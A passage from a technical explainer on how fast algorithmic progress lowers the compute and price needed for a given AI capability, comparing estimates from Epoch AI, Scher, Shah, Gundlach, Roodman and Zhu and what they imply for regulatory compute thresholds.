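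If anything, they may have underestimated scale dependence. They assume that mixture-of-experts designs give a constant twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which the gain keeps growing with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. The article also cites evidence that some gains shrink with scale, since filtering the training text helps small runs but eventually hurts large ones.

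An earlier, smaller experiment suggested the same. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, divided innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. Their colleague Henry Josephson describes the test, run on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in a guest post for Epoch AI. Three innovations from the first group gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, though one of them, FlashAttention, saves time rather than operations. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, gave no training gain. For the transformer itself, the team relied on other research, which puts the gain at 10- to 50-fold at large scale. Josephson estimates that innovations that help only with a lot of compute account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. But he and his colleagues tested only one model size and sorted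 the innovations partly by reading the literature, so their work is more a hypothesis than a measurement.

A reply to the Epoch AI post disputes the post's claim that developers needed large amounts of compute to find the biggest advances. The largest runs in the original papers used around 10^19 FLOP, and the researchers probably first saw the benefit with 5 to 100 times less compute, then used the largest runs mainly to confirm it. If so, a cap on training compute would prevent fewer discoveries than Josephson expects, even if developers needed large training runs to get the full benefit.

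### Which rate applies to a threshold

Because the gains depend on scale, no single half-life describes a whole history of methods. The table shows the gain over an LSTM between 2012 and 2023 at three levels of compute. The middle figure, which the "dark energy" post reports, comes from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' calculations.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Total gain | Half-life (months) |
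|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 20 | about 30 |
| 10^18 | 155 | 18 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3,360 | 11 |

The dates are also uncertain. Forethought spreads the same 155-fold gain over 2017 to 2025 and gets a half-life of 13 months instead of 18. The estimate depends heavily on whether the period includes a long stretch before the transformer, because there were so few large innovations.

The choice of reference model matters most for regulation. A legislature that sets a threshold today starts from the compute a dangerous capability needs with today's best methods. These already include the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, so developers cannot gain from adopting either again. A half-life measured against LSTMs is therefore a poor forecast of how fast a new threshold will weaken, even if it describes the past correctly. Forethought applies this argument to MIRI's draft treaty, which assumes that the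 compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. If much of that fall came from ever-larger runs, a hard cap would last longer than MIRI expects, and there would be less need to restrict research.

That conclusion depends on the next decade's innovations resembling the last decade's. As Forethought also notes, different algorithms may become useful at different scales, so past progress among small models may be a bad guide to progress among much larger ones. A new design with a steeper scaling curve could cut the compute requirement at 10^24 FLOP by a large factor, and small experiments might provide little evidence of this beforehand.

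### What equal-loss comparisons leave out

All the language-model estimates above measure how well a model predicts text, so they mostly miss post-training. *Algorithmic progress in language models* explicitly excludes it, the speedrun stops when the model reaches its target loss, and Gundlach and colleagues leave out reinforcement learning. Yet much of the recent improvement in AI has come from post-training. A better way to train a model to reason can reduce the total compute needed for a given capability without lowering the pretraining loss.

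The method is hard to extend to post-training. Developers publish little about how much compute they spend on it. Reinforcement learning also follows many choices about data and pretraining, so an experimenter would have to hold many more things constant. Its main value is probably in skills that carry over to unfamiliar tasks, and Forethought knows of no agreed measure for these. Reinforcement learning does seem to depend on scale, because a model has to succeed at a task some of the time before training can reinforce its successes, and small models often fail every time. Ho also points to work by Khatri and colleagues (2025), in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. Gundlach and colleagues give the compute-equivalent gain for pretraining as a clean function of compute, but according to Forethought, no study has yet done so for reinforcement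 learning.

Benchmark scores capture some of these gains, but the comparison is less controlled. Ho's best guess is that the total training compute required, including post-training, falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. This gives a half-life of about 3.6 months, with a range of 2 to 12 months. He adds that his answer might change from one day to the next.

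## Estimating the half-life from released models' benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, usually scored by the percentage a model gets right. A released model's score reflects everything its developer did, including post-training, so it captures gains that equal-loss experiments miss. Using these scores also lets researchers study models that are too expensive for them to retrain, but they can't control how those models were trained. They need each model's release date, score and training compute, and for many leading models the compute figure is an outsider's guess.

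A single benchmark is rarely useful for long. GPT-2 would score zero on a hard mathematics test, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 would come close to 100% on an easy test of common sense. Researchers therefore combine many benchmarks into a capability index and estimate how much compute a model needs to reach a given value on that index.

### Putting models on one scale

For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

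score = σ(α × (capability − difficulty))

The method gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark one number for difficulty. The S-shaped function σ turns the gap between them into a score between 0 and 100%, and α sets how steeply a benchmark's scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and values of α that best reproduce all the scores together, so even two models that share no benchmark can be compared.

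The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the team set the difficulty of one common-sense benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version with more convenient numbers as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single number leaves out some specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models score higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on one that uses images.

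### Separating better methods from more compute

The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so both can come in afterwards. Ho and colleagues then apply their equation capability = k ln F + b, with k again the return on training compute F and b the quality of the methods. They proceed as follows:

1. Take a family of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Within the family b is constant, so the slope of capability against ln F is k.
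2. Average k over the families with enough data. These were Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models each, and the average was 0.168.
3. Use this k to calculate b for every other model, as capability − k ln F.
4. Measure how fast b rises among the models that were the most capable at release. It rose by 0.297 a year.
5. Convert the rise into an annual reduction factor: r = exp(0.297/0.168) = exp(1.77), or about 6.

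The half-life is 12 ln 2 × 0.168/0.297, or about 4.7 months.

A rough calculation shows where the sixfold figure comes from. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 a year. With unchanged methods, that rise would have required compute to grow by a factor of exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26, each year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew only about fourfold a year, so better methods must account for the remaining factor of six or seven.

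The weak point is k. The table shows what happens when each family supplies it alone, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Annual reduction, most capable models | Annual reduction, best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 (2 to 10) | 8 (6 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 (1 to 10) | 4 (3 to 6) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 (7 to 50) | 30 (20 to 40) |

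Switching from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1 shortens the estimated half-life from six months to less than three. A low k shortens the estimate in two ways: compute explains less of the observed improvement, so b rises faster, and each unit of b is worth more compute. Ho and colleagues distrust the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to leave it out.

The last column follows the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones. The most capable model may rank first because its training run was huge, while a smaller model uses its compute better. For the models with the highest b, the central estimate is that the compute needed falls ninefold a year (range 3 to 40), which gives a half-life of 3.8 months. This figure is better for a compute threshold, because the threshold's half-life depends on the least compute that anyone needs.

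Depending on how k is estimated, the same set of data can give a half-life anywhere from under three months to more than eight. Using all models with known compute, not just three families, raises k to 0.22 and lowers the annual reduction in compute for the most capable models to 2.7-fold. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the fit attributes some of the gains from better methods to compute. A regression on both compute and release date gives a 20-fold annual reduction, but compute rose steadily over time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

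Ho and colleagues also tried two approaches that do not need k. When they compared models of similar capability, the median reduction in compute was about tenfold a year. When they compared models with similar compute, the median gain in capability was 0.4 a year, equivalent to about an 11-fold reduction in compute if k is 0.168. The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, since both comparisons use the same small collection of models.

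### Fitting a line to the efficiency frontier

Aaron Scher, who co-wrote MIRI's draft treaty, thinks the direct comparison deserves more weight than Ho and colleagues gave it. He objects that their main estimate depends on a value of k derived from only 12 models. His December 2025 estimate for MIRI combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. At the time, the index averaged ten benchmarks.

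For example, 31 models in Scher's data scored at least 30 on the index, the first released on 24 December 2024. He goes through them in order of release and keeps each one that took less compute than all those before it. The five that remain, the last from 10 September 2025, are the efficiency frontier for that score. On a logarithmic scale, the best-fitting line through their compute falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, a factor of about 17. The half-life is 12 × log10(2)/1.22, or 3.0 months. The five models span only eight and a half months, during which the line falls about sevenfold, so even the annual figure is an extrapolation.

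Scher repeated this for every fifth point on the index. At 65, only one model was on the frontier, too few for a line.

| Index level | Models on the frontier | Slope (powers of ten a year) | Annual reduction | Half-life (months) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 16 | 3.0 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 70 | 2.0 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11 | 3.5 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 9 | 3.9 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210 | 1.6 | 9 |
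| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 17 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26 | 2.6 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 17 | 3.0 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.32 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 1.05 | 11 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 0.75 | 6 | 4.8 | 0 |

Some of these rates do not measure progress. At level 50, the twofold annual reduction comes from two models released five weeks apart whose compute differs by about 7%. At level 45, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Efficiency did not improve tenfold in a week, but a line through a few points turns that gap into a 30,000-fold annual reduction.

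Scher summarises the slopes in two ways. The first is a weighted mean. He chose the weights himself, giving more to levels with many models on the frontier and none to levels of 50 or above. The mean slope is 1.76, which gives a 57-fold annual reduction and a half-life of two months. The second is the unweighted median of all twelve slopes, 1.21, which gives a 16-fold annual reduction and a half-life of about three months.

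The median is more trustworthy because it does not depend on how extreme the most extreme slope is. Leaving level 45 out of the weighted mean lowers it to 1.39, or 25-fold a year, so that one level accounts for more than half of the headline figure. The twelve lines are also far from independent. Those for levels 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 all end on the same day in September 2025, which suggests that one small, efficient model set the last point on each. An error in Epoch AI's compute figure for that model would make all five slopes wrong.

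Scher also doubts the 60-fold figure. His overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. That corresponds to a half-life of 2.8 months and a range of about seven weeks to a year.

### The dispute over the slopes

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued that the wide scatter in these results shows that the method is unreliable. When Scher included less certain compute estimates, the annual reduction at level 50 rose from 2-fold to more than 10^16-fold. Scher replied that he was not confident in any particular number, but that even the lower end of his results was mostly above the threefold reduction he had previously believed in. Shah agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

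Shah also suspected that two outliers, Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, were the main cause of the result. Many people believe their developers used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, which would make any efficient successor look like a breakthrough. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted mean fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, while the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about the main cause, but thought the drop in the mean was still large for removing what was effectively one model, Grok 3.

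Removing one frontier model at a time shows which levels' slopes depend heavily on a single model. At level 30, the slope stays between 1.13 and 1.41 whichever model is removed. At level 10, which has three models, it ranges from 0.06 to 7.0, meaning that the compute needed falls each year by anywhere from 13% to a factor of ten million.

Shah would prefer two rates, one for catching up with a wasteful leader and one for catching up with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The distinction is also useful to a legislature, because a threshold based on a model that used far more compute than necessary is too high from the first day, and much of its apparent decay in the first year comes from that mistake.

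Progress may also look faster than it is because developers tune newer models to well-known benchmarks, or because test questions leak into the text those models learn from. Scher accepts both points. Ho and colleagues tested for tuning by comparing nine benchmarks on which leading companies had published results with ten on which they had not. Models scored 0.12 capability units higher on the first group, about a sixth of a year's progress, and random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. But the test does not rule out a bias large enough to matter here. With k at 0.168, a spurious gain of 0.12 looks like a halving of the compute requirement. If the whole gain arose in one year, correcting for it would cut the sixfold estimate to about threefold.

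The choice of benchmarks can have a similar effect. The Artificial Analysis index gives a lot of weight to using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do in 2023. Older models therefore score poorly on it, which makes the progress since then look greater. Some of the older models' scores were also estimates, but the median hardly changed when Scher avoided most of these by starting the analysis in July 2024.

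Missing models can bias the result in either direction. The data lack usable compute estimates for many of the best proprietary models, including o1. If o1 reached level 45 before Grok 3 and with less compute, the line should start lower and fall more gently. But if a secret model was more efficient than any in the data, the true requirement is lower than the measured one. Shah expects the gaps to cause underestimates more often than overestimates. At the bottom of the scale, though, they clearly make the fall look too steep. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass levels 5, 10, 15 and 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3 in 2022 but has no compute estimate, so the line for level 5 starts with a model far better than that level requires.

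Unlike Ho and colleagues, Scher kept distilled models in his data. He argues that developers who are catching up will naturally use existing models to train new ones, so the compute savings are real. The choice made little difference to Ho and colleagues' estimate, which was about fivefold a year with distilled models and sixfold without.

For reasoning models, Scher used each model's score at its highest reasoning effort, so some of the measured reduction in training compute comes from using more compute on each answer. He considers this acceptable because the extra cost is small compared with what a dangerous user could afford, and cites a study in which an AI-written software exploit cost about $24. Shah replies that on the hardest tasks models can do, running costs are large enough to matter.

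Most of Scher's lines above level 25 run from the winter of 2024–25 to the following September, when developers everywhere were adopting the training method behind reasoning models. Epoch AI lists a roughly tenfold gain for early reasoning models, which alone could account for most of the slope over such a short period. Scher counts this gain as progress, which is fair as a description of the past, but his rate will continue only if developers keep finding new ideas of similar value.

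### Errors in estimates of training compute

Even a perfect index would not help if the compute figures were wrong. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows how large the errors can be. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took no more than 10^26 FLOP. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of leading models from public clues, then revised his guess for the Claude Opus 4 series.

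He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens in total. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, that comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His new guess of 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter as much. For the hardware, he now assumed the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips instead of 50,000, and 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit, which usually halves the number of operations a chip can perform per second.

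Nesov had checked his first guess against the profit Anthropic probably makes from running the model, assuming that chips achieve 60% to 70% of their peak performance. To make the smaller model fit the same profit, he lowered the assumed performance to about 40%. With so many unknowns, two guesses that differ fourfold in compute can both fit the public evidence.

An error of that size can make a half-life estimate badly wrong. Suppose two models reach the same score a year apart, and the second seems to have taken a tenth of the compute. The estimated half-life is then 3.6 months. If the compute estimate for the second model is four times too high, the true reduction is 40-fold and the half-life is 2.3 months. If it is four times too low, the reduction is 2.5-fold and the half-life is nine months.

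The errors also do not cancel out in Scher's method. The efficiency frontier keeps the lowest compute figure so far, so an estimate that is much too low stays in and sets the trend, while one that is too high usually drops out. An early version of his analysis found that the compute needed fell about 200-fold a year, because of mistakes in Epoch AI's database, including in the entries for Qwen-3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He corrected the errors he could find, but ordinary noise has the same effect and is much harder to spot.

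His compute figures also cover mostly pretraining, although the scores include the benefits of post-training. He believes post-training added less than 10% to the compute for the great majority of models, with exceptions such as Grok 4. Leaving it out makes the compute requirement seem to fall faster than it would if measured in total compute, which is what the EU, California and New York count. This omission will matter more as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

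### Two forecasts for September 2026

Scher and Shah each recorded a forecast of the least compute that any model scoring 65 on the Artificial Analysis index would have needed by 29 September 2026. They started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model released on 29 September 2025, which scored 65.9 and took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) | Implied annual reduction | Implied half-life (months) |
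|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 | 20 | 2.8 |
| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 | 13 | 3.3 |

The two numbers are close despite the disagreement about method. Shah added that he expected the result to overstate what he would call catch-up algorithmic progress, for reasons such as tuning to benchmarks.

The date has passed, but the index has changed too much to settle the forecasts as written, and no resolution seems to have been published. Artificial Analysis first introduced harder tests, which lowered the best models' scores from as high as 73 to 50 or less, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three of the tests, removed one and changed the weights. On 6 August the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, so no model had yet reached 65 on the new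 scale. Further revisions have followed. Raschka (2026) warns in *AA Intelligence Index* that a difference between scores from two versions may come from the tests as much as from the models.

A fair resolution would require running the original ten benchmarks on the small models of 2026 and having good estimates of those models' compute. The best clue so far is the score of 52 that Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B received in August, one point behind models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. The leading models of late 2025 scored 50 or less after the first revision, so Qwen 3.8 27B would probably have passed 65 on the old scale.

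But a large fall in the size of capable models is weak evidence of an equal fall in training compute, because a small model can be trained on a lot of text. If Qwen 3.8 27B uses all its parameters for every token, the compute in Scher's central forecast would be enough to train it on only 1.2 trillion tokens, and Shah's on 1.9 trillion. Alibaba trained the earlier Qwen 2.5 models on up to 18 trillion. Training Qwen 3.8 27B on that many would have taken about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP, above the top of both intervals and only a little less than DeepSeek's model took. Some other model may have reached the old 65 with much less compute, so this does not disprove either forecast.

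Future forecasts could use a scale designed to remain usable when the tests change. Artificial Analysis now publishes a Progress Index that, like the *Rosetta Stone* scale, estimates general capability across many evaluations.

### Estimates from 2026

Barnett cites three sources for a range of 3- to 60-fold a year. The upper end is Scher's weighted mean, and the lower end comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. The third source, "Ho, 2026", is the Epoch AI article with Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold. This is his judgment after reviewing earlier estimates, so it should not count as an independent measurement.

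Ho lists a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, who measure capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, expressed as the time people need for them. They put the annual reduction at about threefold, with an interval from 2 to 40. He also compares OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3, which took about the same training compute but scores far lower on a broad test of knowledge. From this he works out a reduction of two- to fivefold a year. Both figures are below his own best guess. He admits it is strange that a tenfold annual reduction would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, since the two designs are not very different. He suspects that better training data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the gap, but he is not sure that the numbers add up.

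Leading models have improved faster since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points for models without reasoning. Scores for the same models on both scales suggest that 14 points is about 0.59 *Rosetta Stone* units. With k still at 0.168 and no better methods, that gain would require compute to grow about 33-fold a year. If compute grew fourfold a year, better methods cut the compute needed about eightfold a year, giving a half-life of four months. If compute did not grow, the half-life was about two and a half months. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which favours the shorter figure for that period.

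## Estimating the fall in the price of running a model

Developers mostly keep their training compute secret, but they publish what they charge per million tokens, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies of the price lists. Analysts can therefore measure how fast the price of a fixed capability falls without guessing the size of any training run. This rate isn't the half-life of a training threshold, because a price reflects inference compute, which developers can reduce by spending more on training.

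### From price lists to a half-life

The procedure is the one Scher used for training compute, with dollars in place of FLOP. The analyst fixes a benchmark score, keeps only the prices that set a new low among models reaching that score, and fits a line to the logarithms of those prices.

Epoch AI published the data behind its 2025 estimates, so anyone can follow the steps. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 scored 64.8%. These are the successive lowest prices for a model at least that good:

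| Date | Model | Dollars per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, new version | 0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.13 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.07 |

The price fell more than 280-fold in 22 months. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that the same figure appears in Stanford's AI Index. The endpoints give a 21-fold fall per year, and the fitted line gives 16-fold, or a half-life of three months. Raising the required score to 68%, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, removes the first row and lowers the rate to about 9-fold per year, or a half-life of 3.7 months. A single price cut by OpenAI in early 2023 therefore accounts for much of the faster rate.

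Measured prices fall much more slowly when the estimate doesn't hold a score fixed. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Comparing each model only with itself, as statistical agencies do for software, Zhu found that prices fell by about 10% a year, a half-life of almost seven years. Developers seldom reprice an old model, so nearly all the savings come from switching to a new one. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, tracked prices by market tier and found half-lives of 13 months for economy models and 19 months for mid-tier ones. But an economy model today can do much more than one from 2023, so the price of a given capability falls faster than these figures suggest.

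### Price per token

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis used 36 prices from November 2021 to February 2025 and six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and people's votes between chatbots. Each price averages the charges for input and output tokens, with input weighted three to one. Epoch AI fitted a line wherever at least four models in succession set a record low price. Prices fell by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold, which is a half-life of 2.1 months. The price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40-fold a year, a half-life of 2.3 months.

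The rate of 900-fold a year is for GPT-4o's score on the same questions, and the evidence for it is thin. It comes from four models released over seven months, during which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, or about 62-fold. Without the last of these, a small Microsoft model called Phi 4, the trend would end with DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the rate would be roughly 150-fold. Epoch AI found that the fastest declines all began after January 2024, and that leaving out earlier prices raises the median rate from 50-fold to 200-fold, but was unsure whether such rates would last.

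Scher ran the same calculation in an appendix to his estimate for MIRI, on up to 139 models released between November 2022 and September 2025. Across thirteen levels of the Artificial Analysis index, the annual price reduction ranged from 3-fold to 970-fold. The median was 37-fold, a half-life of 2.3 months, and his weighted mean was 82-fold, a half-life of 1.9 months. His results agree with Epoch AI's partly because both took most of their prices from Artificial Analysis.

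### Price per completed task

The cost of an answer is the price per token times the number of tokens. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so they can be expensive per task even when their price per token is low. In an example from Scher, Alibaba's older Qwen2.5-72B used 8.5 million output tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis tests, at a cost of about $3.40. The newer Qwen3-30B-A3B, a smaller reasoning model that scores higher, used about 60 million and cost about $38.

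At the top of the market, the cost of a task can also rise when a price falls. Anthropic cut its charge for storing text that a model will reread by 75% when it released Claude Fable 5.1. *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the new model's cost per task on the Artificial Analysis index still rose from $3.14 to $3.69, because its reasoning and answers cost more per task.

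Per-token prices can also miss a saving when a newer model uses fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models that solved roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. The total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a half-life of five months, although the price per token must have nearly tripled.

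Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 analysis because their token use would make the comparison misleading. It also checked six of its trends against the full cost of running the benchmark and found similar declines. The largest gap was in a trend where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the full cost fell 200-fold. By February 2026, Epoch AI no longer considered the per-token data ideal evidence, partly because developers may have tuned models to the benchmarks. It estimated that the cost of a given capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

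That range matches the most careful per-task study, *The Price of Progress* (2025). Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues took the lowest available token prices from archived Artificial Analysis pages, from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch AI's own benchmark runs. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. The other benchmarks are AIME (competition mathematics problems) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software). Hans Gundlach also led the transformer experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

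Instead of fitting one line per score, they fitted a single equation to each benchmark:

ln(cost) = β0 + β1 × ln(s / (1 − s)) + β2 × t

Here s is the score as a fraction and t is time in years. The middle term accounts for the higher cost of better models, so β2 measures how cost changes over time at a fixed score. The annual reduction factor is e^(−β2). The main fit excludes any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

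| Benchmark | Prices in the fit | Annual reduction (90% interval) | Half-life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 53 | 5.3 (2.4 to 11.5) | 5.0 |
| AIME | 42 | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 13 | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | 5.4 |

The SWE-bench interval is so wide that it includes a rising price. For GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues also fitted separate lines to bands of scores. The price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest, giving half-lives of 2.4 and 16 months. They attribute the gap between their results and Epoch AI's much higher ones to counting tokens, starting later and so missing the first years of the market, and having almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

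The main update from 2026, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought*, found a somewhat faster fall. It measured the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, a half-life of a little over three months. The annual fall was 7- to 10-fold for games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

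How fast the price falls also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, so the half-life lengthens from 1.9 months to 5.4. In one example from the early period, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for $0.0004 a question.

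Zhu gets a much slower rate. After adjusting for quality, token prices fell by 0.73 log points a year over 2025 and 2026, which is about 2.1-fold a year, or a half-life of 11 months. The price per completed task stopped falling because token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's rate is probably slower than Roodman's because Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Roodman looks for the cheapest model that reaches an old score. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar effect on AIME, where including models that were not good value lowered the annual price reduction from 11.7-fold to 7-fold.

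Zhu also shows how much these estimates depend on the choice of benchmarks. When he excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the price index moved by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the headline rate. Leaked questions can distort the measured gaps between models without changing their order, and a price trend at fixed quality depends on those gaps.

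| Estimate | What is priced | Period | Annual reduction | Half-life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens | 2021–2025 | 9 to 900, median 50 | 3.8 to 1.2, median 2.1 |
| Scher | Tokens | 2022–2025 | Median 37, weighted mean 82 | 2.3, 1.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark | 2024–2025 | 5 to 10 | 5.2 to 3.6 |
| Roodman | Reaching a benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13 | 3.2 |
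| Zhu | Tokens, whole market | 2025–2026 | 2.1 | 11 |

The third and fourth rows are the best guide to how cheaply someone can get a capability, because they include all the tokens and are based on the cheapest models.

### Removing what is not algorithmic

A price can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with better algorithms. The price of a completed task is a product of four things:

price = N × c × (1/u) × m

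N is the number of operations the task takes, and c is the cost of one operation on a chip running at full capacity. The utilisation u is the share of that capacity that goes into work someone pays for. The last factor, m, is the price divided by the cost, so it equals 1 when the seller breaks even.

If each factor changes at a steady rate, the yearly reductions multiply:

r(price) = r(algorithms) × r(hardware) × r(utilisation) × r(margins)

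The inverse half-lives therefore add, as they did for chips and algorithms in the cost of training:

1/h(price) = 1/h(algorithms) + 1/h(hardware) + 1/h(utilisation) + 1/h(margins)

A factor that stays constant does not contribute to the fall in price. The price halves at least as fast as the number of operations, as long as no other factor pushes the price up.

Algorithms and utilisation are hard to separate in practice. Distillation reduces N because a smaller model does the same work, and sparse attention reduces it by letting a model skip most of the comparisons between tokens. Paged attention raises u by wasting less of a chip's memory, so the chip can serve more users at once. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together, which keeps the chip busier but does not save operations.

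Margins can change quickly. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026. Margins can also be negative. One reader of Roodman and Bye's article objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the measured decline in price may reflect a subsidy.

Gundlach and colleagues remove the effect of profit margins by looking only at open-weight models. Anyone can download these models' parameters, so many companies can offer the same model and none can charge much more than the chips cost. The team then removes the effect of cheaper hardware by assuming that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which is a reduction factor of 1.43 a year (1/0.7) and a half-life of 23 months.

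| Stage | GPQA Diamond: annual reduction | Half-life (months) | AIME: annual reduction | Half-life (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 3.4 |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| After the hardware correction | 3.2 | 7.1 | 3.3 | 7.0 |

This is the basis for their estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the cost about threefold a year. On GPQA Diamond, margins account for a factor of 5.3/4.6, or about 1.15 a year, which corresponds to a half-life of 58 months. The inverse half-lives add up as they should, since 1/58 + 1/23 + 1/7.1 is about 1/5. On AIME, margins account for a factor of 2.5, almost as much as algorithms.

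The two final figures agree more closely than the data justify. Their 90% intervals run from 1.5 to 6.8 and from 1.4 to 7.9, so the half-life could be anywhere from four months to more than two years. The step from all models to open-weight ones is also questionable, because it attributes the whole difference to competition. Companies such as OpenAI and Google may have improved their private methods faster than open developers did, and in that case the calculation leaves out some real algorithmic progress.

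The hardware correction may be slightly too large. Gundlach and colleagues cite a trend that, according to the source's title, is a 30% annual improvement in performance per dollar. That improvement lowers costs by 23%, not 30%. With this change, the final figures become about 3.5 and 3.6, and the half-lives become about six and a half months.

Utilisation, the share of capacity in paid use, matters more. The calculation has no separate term for it, so any improvement is counted in the threefold figure. If utilisation had grown by a third each year, for example from 30% to 40% in one year, the algorithmic reduction on GPQA Diamond would be 2.4-fold instead of 3.2-fold, and the half-life would be more than nine months.

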